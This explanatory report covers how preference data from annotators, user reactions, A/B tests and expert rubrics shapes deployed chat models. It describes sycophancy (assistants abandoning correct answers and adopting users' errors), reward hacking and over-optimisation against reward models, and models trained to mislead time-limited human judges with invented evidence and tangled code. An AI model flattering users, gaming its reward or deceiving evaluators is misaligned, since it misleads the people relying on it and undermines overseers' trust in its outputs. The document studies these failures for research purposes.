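# Where preference feedback for deployed language models comes from, and which behaviour it reinforces

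## How a preference signal changes a model's behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that a developer trains on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This model can continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta turn it into a chat assistant through later training, called post-training. They repeat parts of post-training after release, so the model behind a product can change several times a year. Much of this work uses preference data, meaning records of which answers people judged better or how they rated single answers.

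Preference data comes mainly from curated feedback and user signals. Curated feedback consists of judgements that selected people make for the developer, following written guidelines or a rubric (a list of explicit criteria, usually with points). A user signal is anything a user does in the product that the developer reads as a judgement. It can be explicit, such as pressing a thumbs-up button, or implicit, such as continuing the chat or accepting a code edit. User signals cost little to collect and come from the people the product serves, but they favour whatever those people happen to like. One familiar result is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. Researchers have also looked for manipulation, deception and dependence.

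### The stages of post-training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after withdrawing a sycophantic update to its GPT-4o model, describes the usual order of training. OpenAI first applies supervised fine-tuning to a pre-trained model, training it to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models, which makes such responses more probable. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and OpenAI's scoring system rates them.

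Between the two stages, someone has to collect judgements and turn them into a score. The classic method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. Contractors wrote example answers, then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The team used about 13,000 prompts for the fine-tuning, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. These datasets are small compared with the text used in pre-training, but the effect was large. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

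Training has since become more complex. Nathan Lambert reports in *Training Overview*, a chapter of his textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, that leading models by 2026 go through many rounds of training. Developers add rewards that a program can verify, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right, and some train separate specialist models and merge them at the end. Developers still use human preference where no program can check the answer, which is the case for most of what people ask a chat assistant.

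Developers mostly train on choices between answers, and they use ratings of single answers more often as supplementary information, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*. Chat products sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better. Some companies train on the choice, while others use it only to compare models. In either case, the chosen answer is only the better of the two shown, and both may be wrong.

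### Two kinds of reward model

Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people can supply, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict how people would judge an answer. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.

The most common design learns from pairs. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a hidden strength and takes the chance that A beats B to be A's share of their combined strength. If the strength of an answer with score r is e^r, the chance becomes e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)), and dividing top and bottom by e^(r_A) leaves the form that Lambert gives in *Reward Modeling*:

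P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that a human judge prefers either one is 50%. If one scores 1 point higher, the predicted probability that the judge prefers it is about 73%, and with a gap of 2 points it is about 88%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as scores of −2 and −3. During training, the developer minimises −log sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser), averaged over all pairs. If the reward model scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31 when the judge also chose A and 1.31 when the judge chose B, and the higher loss produces a larger correction to the network.

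Thumbs and emoji do not come in pairs. For these, developers can train a classifier that predicts whether one particular signal will occur:

P(signal | conversation, answer) = sigmoid(s)

Here s is the network's raw output, p is the predicted probability, and y is 1 where the signal occurred and 0 where it did not. The loss for each example is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a classifier, built at Meta for heart reactions. When most users never press anything, their silence enters the data as a zero, so a good answer that nobody marked gets the same label as a bad one. The pairwise form avoids this problem. The classifier also ranks answers by the probability of a reaction, so an answer with a 3% chance of a thumbs-up ranks above one with a 2% chance, whether the difference comes from accuracy or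 charm.

### From score to behaviour

In reinforcement learning the model receives a prompt and writes responses, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. A reward signal is the number that this process raises, and in a commercial system it is usually a weighted sum:

R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + …

OpenAI lists among its considerations whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec (its published description of intended behaviour), and whether users like them. When these conflict, the result depends on how much weight each gets. In an invented example, a candid answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on quality but three points lower on predicted thumbs ratings. With a weight of 1 on quality and 0.2 on thumbs ratings, the candid answer wins by 0.4. If the weight on thumbs ratings rises to 0.5, the flattering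 answer wins by 0.5, even though the quality scores and their weight haven't changed.

Left alone, this procedure can carry a model a long way from sensible text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. They measure the distance as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they part. The training goal becomes

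average of [ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

for prompts x and answers y, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still used it in 2026, according to Lambert, in *Regularization*, who also derives what the ideal solution looks like: the probability of each answer equals its probability under the reference model, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one.

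That formula shows how training can turn a mild preference among judges into a strong tendency in the model. Take two answers that the reference model gives equally often, with a score gap of 1, so that about 73% of judges prefer the higher-scoring one. With β = 1, the trained model also gives that answer about 73% of the time. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, the gap is multiplied by ten and the model gives that answer more than 99.99% of the time. Real training only approaches this ideal, but a weak penalty can still make the model give the preferred answer almost every time, even though about a quarter of judges preferred the other.

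### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. It often goes with over-optimisation, in which the measured reward keeps rising during training while the quality it stands for rises at first and then falls. Both are instances of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised model also gets better scores from the reward model on new examples, but those scores are a faulty measure of quality.

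Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the pattern at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold model", in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. As optimisation continued, the proxy score rose, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

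They also tested best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n answers, and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The same decline appeared. The gold score followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the entire gain is gone. They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was d(a − b·log d).

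Part of the effect comes from selecting on noise. If the proxy score equals true quality plus an independent error, picking the highest scores also favours responses whose errors happen to be positive. When quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. But such noise would only slow the rise in true quality, and Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall. Lambert attributes the false gains to regions of the reward model that do not correspond to real use. Behaviours that score well in these regions include the stock phrases, hedging, constant apologies and needless length seen in early chat models.

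Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The popular KL penalty stopped the model earlier on the same curve but did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance, though the team warned that this result might depend on their settings. The gold scores came from a model, but Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes an experiment at Anthropic that used real human preferences. Researchers split the data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other.

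Both experiments concern the difference between a reward model's scores and the judgements it is trained to predict. With user signals, what people approve of can also differ from what serves them. More data does not remove this second difference, because a reward model that predicted thumbs-up ratings perfectly would still favour flattery if users gave flattery a thumbs-up.

### Three routes from users to the model

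Developers can turn user behaviour into a score and use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the model to give answers that score higher. This affects the model more strongly than the other routes do, because the signal influences every update.

A preference signal can also filter training examples. A developer may fine-tune the model on conversations that users liked, or use rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers and is fine-tuned on the one that a reward model scores highest. Han and colleagues used a version of rejection sampling, updating Meta's model on the best of four candidate answers. The model only imitates its training examples, but the signal determines which examples those are. The best-of-n results of Gao and colleagues show that selection alone is enough to cause over-optimisation.

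Finally, user behaviour can decide which version ships. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives users one of two versions and compares what they do. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Good responses from the users who tried it led OpenAI to release the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. At Meta, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports an A/B test for every model update, with engagement (how many people use a product and how much) as the primary measure of success. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) instead describes accepted suggestions and recurring engagement as guardrails, meant to catch a candidate that reaches its targets by becoming less useful. Such guardrails still make it harder to release a version that users return to less often.

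Choosing which version of a model to release by a product metric (an aggregate of user behaviour, such as daily users or time spent) shapes behaviour even if no user signal enters training. Candidate versions differ in tone and agreeableness for many reasons, including chance, and the choice favours the traits that raise the metric. Han and colleagues found that the rate of heart reactions varied between versions of Meta's chat model that nobody had trained directly for hearts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has described a general model of such selection, in which patterns inside an AI system gain or lose influence.

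A rough calculation shows how much agreeableness could drift when a team releases whichever candidate model scores best on a product metric. Suppose the team builds five candidates whose agreeableness is normally distributed and correlates at 0.5 with the metric. On average, the best of the five will score 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on the metric, and so will be about 0.58 standard deviations above the mean in agreeableness. If each new round starts from the previous winner and the candidates vary as much as before, agreeableness rises by nearly three standard deviations over five rounds. These assumptions are generous, and a handful of release decisions carries far less information than millions of individual rewards. But the drift can happen without anyone intending it, and an audit of the training data would not reveal it.

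A/B tests have a further weakness when users adjust to the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that what people ask depends on the answers they got before, so two versions soon receive different prompts. If one version handles code badly and its users stop asking for code, its average rating can rise even though the model hasn't improved. The paper recommends estimating performance separately for each important class of prompt.

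### Who judges, and what they can know

Any preference signal reflects only what the judge could notice. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors had not written the prompts and could misread what the user wanted. They had also asked the contractors to mark potentially harmful answers, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Users know what they meant, but they often ask because they do not know the answer, so they cannot tell a correct reply from a confident one. Lambert records a question that originated with John Schulman, a co-author of both OpenAI papers, about whether people should judge responses to their own prompts, given that this invites sycophancy.

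Timing also limits what the judge can take into account. A thumbs-up can come seconds after reading, before the user has run the code or acted on the advice. Retention, the share of users who come back after a set time, is measured later, but Han and colleagues caution that such long-term signals are much harder to model because they may have little to do with any particular response. The standard training set-up also treats one prompt and one answer as a complete episode. An answer that pleases the user today but leaves them worse off next month therefore receives its full reward, unless one of the judges can foresee the harm.

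## Paid annotators working from written guidelines

In the spring of 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each described in detail how they had paid people to judge a chat model's answers. OpenAI gave its workers long instructions, while Anthropic mostly let its workers use their own judgement. Anthropic released part of its data, so other researchers could examine which behaviour its workers had favoured.

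### Choosing and instructing the judges

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues asked candidates to flag sensitive text and rank model answers, then compared the results with their own judgements, looking for roughly 75% agreement on each task. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of 7, with a pass mark of about 6. They were also asked for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, and hoped this question would help it choose a team that together covered a broad range. The final choice was subjective, but the screening favoured people whose judgements already matched those of OpenAI's researchers.

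The guidelines asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. These aims can conflict, and contractors labelling the training data had to put helpfulness to the user first. Ouyang and colleagues explained that training a model to refuse some requests involved difficult design decisions, which they left for later work. For the final evaluation, OpenAI reversed the order and told the contractors that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more. A much more helpful answer could still win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law.

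These instructions visibly affected InstructGPT's behaviour. It usually did what users asked even when this could cause harm, and when told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Labellers also had instructions to reward humility about uncertain facts, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this partly explained why the model often hedged. For example, it answered that nobody could accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed.

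Anthropic took a looser approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), letting crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It hoped that data from a varied crowd would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Each worker talked with a model, saw two answers at every turn and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer. Anthropic selected its regular workers by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, without checking whether their choices were sound.

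A reward model trained mainly on either the helpfulness or the harmlessness dataset did much worse than chance on the other, because helpful answers sometimes assist with harmful requests and harmless answers sometimes avoid the question. Training on a mixture of the two largely solved this problem.

### Agreement and representativeness

OpenAI's training labellers, who had passed a screening test, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a comparison group from the same vendors, but did not screen them or use their judgements for training. This group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, so the screening did not select unusually consistent labellers.

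A simple model shows what 72.6% agreement implies for a single label. Suppose that most labellers would favour one of the two answers in each pair, and that each labeller independently picks that answer with probability p. Two labellers agree when both pick it or both pick the other, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726

and p is about 0.84. Roughly one label in six would then go against the majority view. To save money, OpenAI collected only one contractor's judgement for most comparisons, so the data seldom showed where labellers disagreed.

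A reward model can average out some of these differences. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. Labellers who had supplied no training data also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. The model had therefore learned preferences that similar contractors shared, but this is weak evidence of what the wider public prefers.

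At Anthropic, crowdworkers agreed with the researchers who hired them only about 63% of the time. This is not quite the same measure as OpenAI's 72.6%, and it is based on only about 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues suspected were a poor sample. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, probably because it had averaged over many workers.

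Neither workforce was representative of the people who would use the models. Of the 19 OpenAI labellers who answered a voluntary survey, three-quarters were under 35 and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. About 96% of OpenAI's dataset was in English. Anthropic recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, mainly in the United States. When it vetted them, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data.

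Ouyang and colleagues stated that they had not aligned InstructGPT to "human values" in general. The model reflected the preferences of their labellers and of the researchers, who wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers also influenced it, because they supplied most of the prompts for the reward model. Many of these customers had come from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which biased the group towards the company's own contacts. The researchers also warned that a customer might want a model that maximises the time users spend on a platform, even if the users do not want this. The labellers could not see such purposes because they did not know where each answer would appear.

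### Flattery in curated data

Paid annotators have no obvious reason to reward answers that flatter someone else, and training on their labels made OpenAI's model more truthful in some respects. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. The researchers had told the crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to check many facts.

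The resulting reward model had the same weakness. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it chose the better answer 86% of the time, but its three most confident mistakes were all failures of honesty. In one, it scored a fluent explanation of American presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors much higher than an admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues concluded that once a model's errors become subtle enough, human feedback no longer penalises them properly.

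In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested for sycophancy in five assistants trained with human feedback: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The researchers asked the assistants to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, and varied what the user said about the text. The assistants commented more positively when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negatively when the user said they disliked it.

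When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants sometimes abandoned correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer at the start, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Llama 2 was affected most and GPT-4 least. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants also used that name in discussing it, even though they could name the real poet when asked.

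To see whether preference data encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The team then fitted a formula to the crowdworkers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α_1 φ_1 + … + α_23 φ_23)

Here φ_i is +1 if feature i favours answer A, −1 if it favours B and 0 if it favours neither, and α_i is the feature's weight, estimated from the data. The sum serves the same purpose as the gap between two scores in a pairwise reward model, but each feature's contribution is visible. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data did.

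Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of the crowdworkers' choices, though not always the strongest. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. A single feature changed the probability of winning by at most about 6 percentage points, but training can amplify a preference of that size. A preference of 56% to 44% corresponds to a score gap of 0.24. With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.1), a model that initially gave both answers equally often would in theory give the favoured one about 92% of the time after training. This assumes the two answers are otherwise equal, whereas a false but agreeable answer would usually lose points for being false.

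Sharma and colleagues also tested crowdworkers and the reward model used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they compared a truthful correction with a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Five crowdworkers judged each pair. They also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

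These crowdworkers could not always tell which answer was right, and the researchers had barred them from looking it up. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so they were not protecting their own beliefs. The sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had prompted a model to write them and used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. The experiment therefore shows how judges can fail when they face very convincing falsehoods, but not how often ordinary training produces such answers.

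Training had a mixed effect on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased comments and the repetition of users' mistakes both increased. But when Claude 2's reward model was used to select the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the selected answers repeated users' mistakes less often and deferred less to their wrong suggestions. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so training the model to imitate text and example answers had probably contributed too.

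### Judges under time limits

Annotators usually have limited time for each judgement, and a model might learn to exploit this. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions about long stories and programming problems. They trained small models with reinforcement learning and asked people to judge answers from before and after training. The 35 people who judged the story answers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases.

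Wen and colleagues used three reward signals. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that human judges mostly wrote a few simple tests.

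| Training reward | Human approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories: Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their answers more often. In one of the story settings, the judges did worse than chance. They had not become careless, since those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. The trained story model defended wrong answers with more coherent arguments and more believable invented evidence. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, and some of its faulty programs passed all of the judges' tests.

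Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code behind these experiments and found serious problems. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training program cut them to fewer than 500. GPT-4o classified about 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could reward a persuasive argument without being able to check it.

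Chandna and colleagues then reran the story experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, let it reason step by step, and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking. When they removed the story text but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but reward hacking still did not return. The missing text explains why the model could not learn the task, but the original reward hacking also seems to have depended on the older model or the lack of step-by-step reasoning.

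Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, and that real annotators have no time to check long articles. But their own judges could read the story, so the reward models were given less information than the people they stood in for.

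The programming result is harder to dismiss. Truncation affected roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect, though they did not repeat any of the human evaluations. They accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading models in real products, and doubt only that these experiments show how strongly ordinary annotator feedback has this effect.

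### AI judges, written principles and expertise

Anthropic began to replace some human judgements with AI judgements at the end of 2022. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a language model judged which answers were less harmful according to a written list of principles, the "constitution". For Claude 2, in 2023, people judged helpfulness and AI judged harmlessness. An AI judge applies the written principles to every comparison, but it can still reward a convincing falsehood if it does not recognise it as false.

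Sharma and colleagues placed a user's request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored, and the model's choices became less sycophantic. However, the instruction could not supply knowledge the reward model lacked. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model without the instruction picked a sycophantic answer from 4,096 candidates about 75% of the time. A judge that always recognised the truth would have done so about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the candidates in those cases was truthful.

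Basing rewards on a program's checks avoids relying on fallible judges, but the checks must be thorough. In Wen and colleagues' study, the programming model learned to mislead people when its reward was based on two easy tests. In further experiments that rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

Where no such check exists, the judge's knowledge still matters. OpenAI told its InstructGPT labellers to skip comparisons they lacked the expertise to judge, which kept poor judgements out of the data but left those subjects without feedback. In 2025 it asked physicians to write point-scored criteria for answers about one of those subjects, health.

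## Expert rubrics: HealthBench and ChatGPT's answers to people in distress

The physicians' criteria became part of HealthBench, a test of medical conversation that OpenAI released in May 2025. Because the physicians wrote them in advance, a language model could use them to grade answers that no physician had seen. Researchers soon used rubrics like these to train models as well as test them. OpenAI also used expert ratings and written definitions to change how ChatGPT answers people in distress.

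### From a physician's judgement to a score

OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries on HealthBench, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The test contains 5,000 simulated conversations covering 26 medical specialties and 49 languages. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that some were generated synthetically and others came from people deliberately trying to make models fail.

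Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test must reply to it as well as it can. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in all. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese test, gives the median as 11 per conversation. Each criterion describes something that a reply either does or does not do. Replies gain points for desirable features and lose points for faults, and more important criteria carry more points. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a version of the test that the UK government hosts, classes 39% of the criteria as completeness, 33% as accuracy, 16% as attention to context, 8% as communication and 4% as following instructions.

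Another language model does the grading. OpenAI used GPT-4.1, as HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports. The grader decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the score is

score = points of all criteria met / total of the positive points available

In an invented example, a 58-year-old man writes that he has felt pressure in his chest for an hour and asks which antacid to take. The model's reply urges him to call an ambulance but also includes a dangerous false claim.

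| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call the emergency services now | +10 | yes | 10 |
| Explains that a heart attack can feel like indigestion | +6 | yes | 6 |
| Asks about breathlessness, sweating or pain in the arm | +4 | no | 0 |
| Uses plain language | +2 | yes | 2 |
| Claims that relief from an antacid rules out a heart problem | −8 | yes | −8 |

The reply earns 10 of the 22 available points, a score of 0.45. Without the false claim, it would have earned 18 points, or 0.82. Points gained on one criterion can also make up for points lost on another. A reply that never mentions the emergency services but gets everything else right would earn 12 points, or 0.55, and score higher than the one that told the man to call an ambulance. *ClinConsensus* instead uses a threshold, so a reply has to meet enough criteria together.

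Physicians who wrote replies without AI help scored 0.13 on HealthBench, according to Inspect Evals. With help from April 2025 models, they scored 0.48, about the same as the models alone (0.49). Many criteria reward including something, so a short, sound reply can miss most of the points, and the low score does not show that most of the doctors' advice was wrong. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI has since claimed that GPT-5.4 outperforms doctors with unlimited time and web access on a successor test, HealthBench Professional.

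### Agreement between physicians and the grader

Physicians also graded replies themselves, which allowed OpenAI to check the model grader. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 34 criteria that physicians had agreed were important. Usually two physicians graded each case, and they still disagreed in 22.5% of cases about whether the reply met the criterion.

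Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case and from chance. Physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies but split on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test conversations might reduce disagreement, but missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

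GPT-4.1, as the grader, achieved a macro F1 score of 0.709 against the physicians' grades, where a perfect score is 1. F1 combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that were right with the share of met criteria that it found. Macro F1 averages this score with the equivalent one for "not met". On OpenAI's measure, agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both among physicians and between physicians and the grader. The grader can do much better on some material. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, GPT-4.1 matched the final human verdict on 189 of 197 items, on which two physicians had also agreed closely with each other.

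A grader that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other may be good enough for comparing models. Training requires a more accurate grader, because a model can learn to exploit any mistake the grader makes consistently.

### Rubrics as a training reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used rubrics to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions with reference answers. Writing that many rubrics by hand would have cost too much, so they had OpenAI models turn each reference answer into a list of criteria, with an average of about 7.5 per question. For a question about treating severe acidosis, for example, the rubric rewarded the correct formula, a safe dose for the first four hours and an explanation of why doctors should not correct the whole deficit at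 once.

During training, the model wrote 16 answers to each question and GPT-4o-mini graded them. The algorithm then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the grader checks each criterion and a formula adds up the results:

r = (w_1 c_1 + … + w_k c_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

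Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and w_j is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. Pitfalls were phrased positively, as in "avoids misinformation". An answer that meets one essential and one optional criterion but misses an important one scores 1.3/2.0 = 0.65. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one overall mark from 1 to 10. A developer can trace an explicit score to individual criteria, but training on the overall mark produced the better model. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights brittle and hard to tune.

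The best version achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions, over a baseline in which the grader gave an overall mark without a rubric. Rubrics written for each question did better than a single list of general criteria applied to every question.

A further experiment used 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing. All three rubric rewards in this table used an overall mark.

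| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall mark, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, using a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the grader a reference answer without any rubric raised the score by 7.8 points. Turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2 points. Much of the gain thus came from the expert knowledge in the reference answer. The physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model derived from that answer.

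GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the HealthBench results, so some of the improvement may be specific to that grader. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its questions have fixed correct answers, but the gain there was smaller. The generated rubrics could also repeat mistakes in the questions. One science question was about "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", and its rubric assigned 4 points to explaining what immulcifiers do.

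### ChatGPT and people in distress

In October 2025, six months after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI reported that it had used clinicians' judgements to change ChatGPT's default model. Its report, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), covers psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed. Some wrote ideal responses or analysed the model's replies, and others rated the safety of different models or gave general advice.

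OpenAI wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and the desired and undesired replies to them. Outside experts reviewed its definitions. The taxonomy for emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from concerning patterns, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI used the taxonomies to train and evaluate the model, but did not explain how it incorporated them into the reward or how much weight it gave them.

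When a user says they prefer talking to an AI over real people, the model should encourage contact with others. In OpenAI's published example, ChatGPT replies that it is there to add to what people give the user, not to replace them. It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier, which also invites the user to keep chatting.

OpenAI reported the following changes. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two comparisons are with the August version of GPT-5.

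| Area | Non-compliant replies in real use | Undesired replies, judged by clinicians | Compliance in automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | −65% | −39% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | −65% | −52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about −80% | −42% | 50% → 97% |

All these figures come from OpenAI. The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found a clear improvement, but the automated tests showed a larger one. For emotional reliance, the automated figures imply that failures fell by 94%, from 50% of replies to 3%. The two evaluations used different comparison models and conversations, which may explain part of the gap. The automated tests also measured compliance with the taxonomies OpenAI had used to teach the model, so a reply could comply with them and still seem wrong to a clinician.

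The choice of test cases probably helped the new model too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the tests around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. If some of those failures happened by chance, even an unchanged model would do better on a second attempt. The addendum also reports that the hallucination rate on short factual questions rose from 49% to 52% with the new model. The increase is small, and nothing shows that the mental health training caused it.

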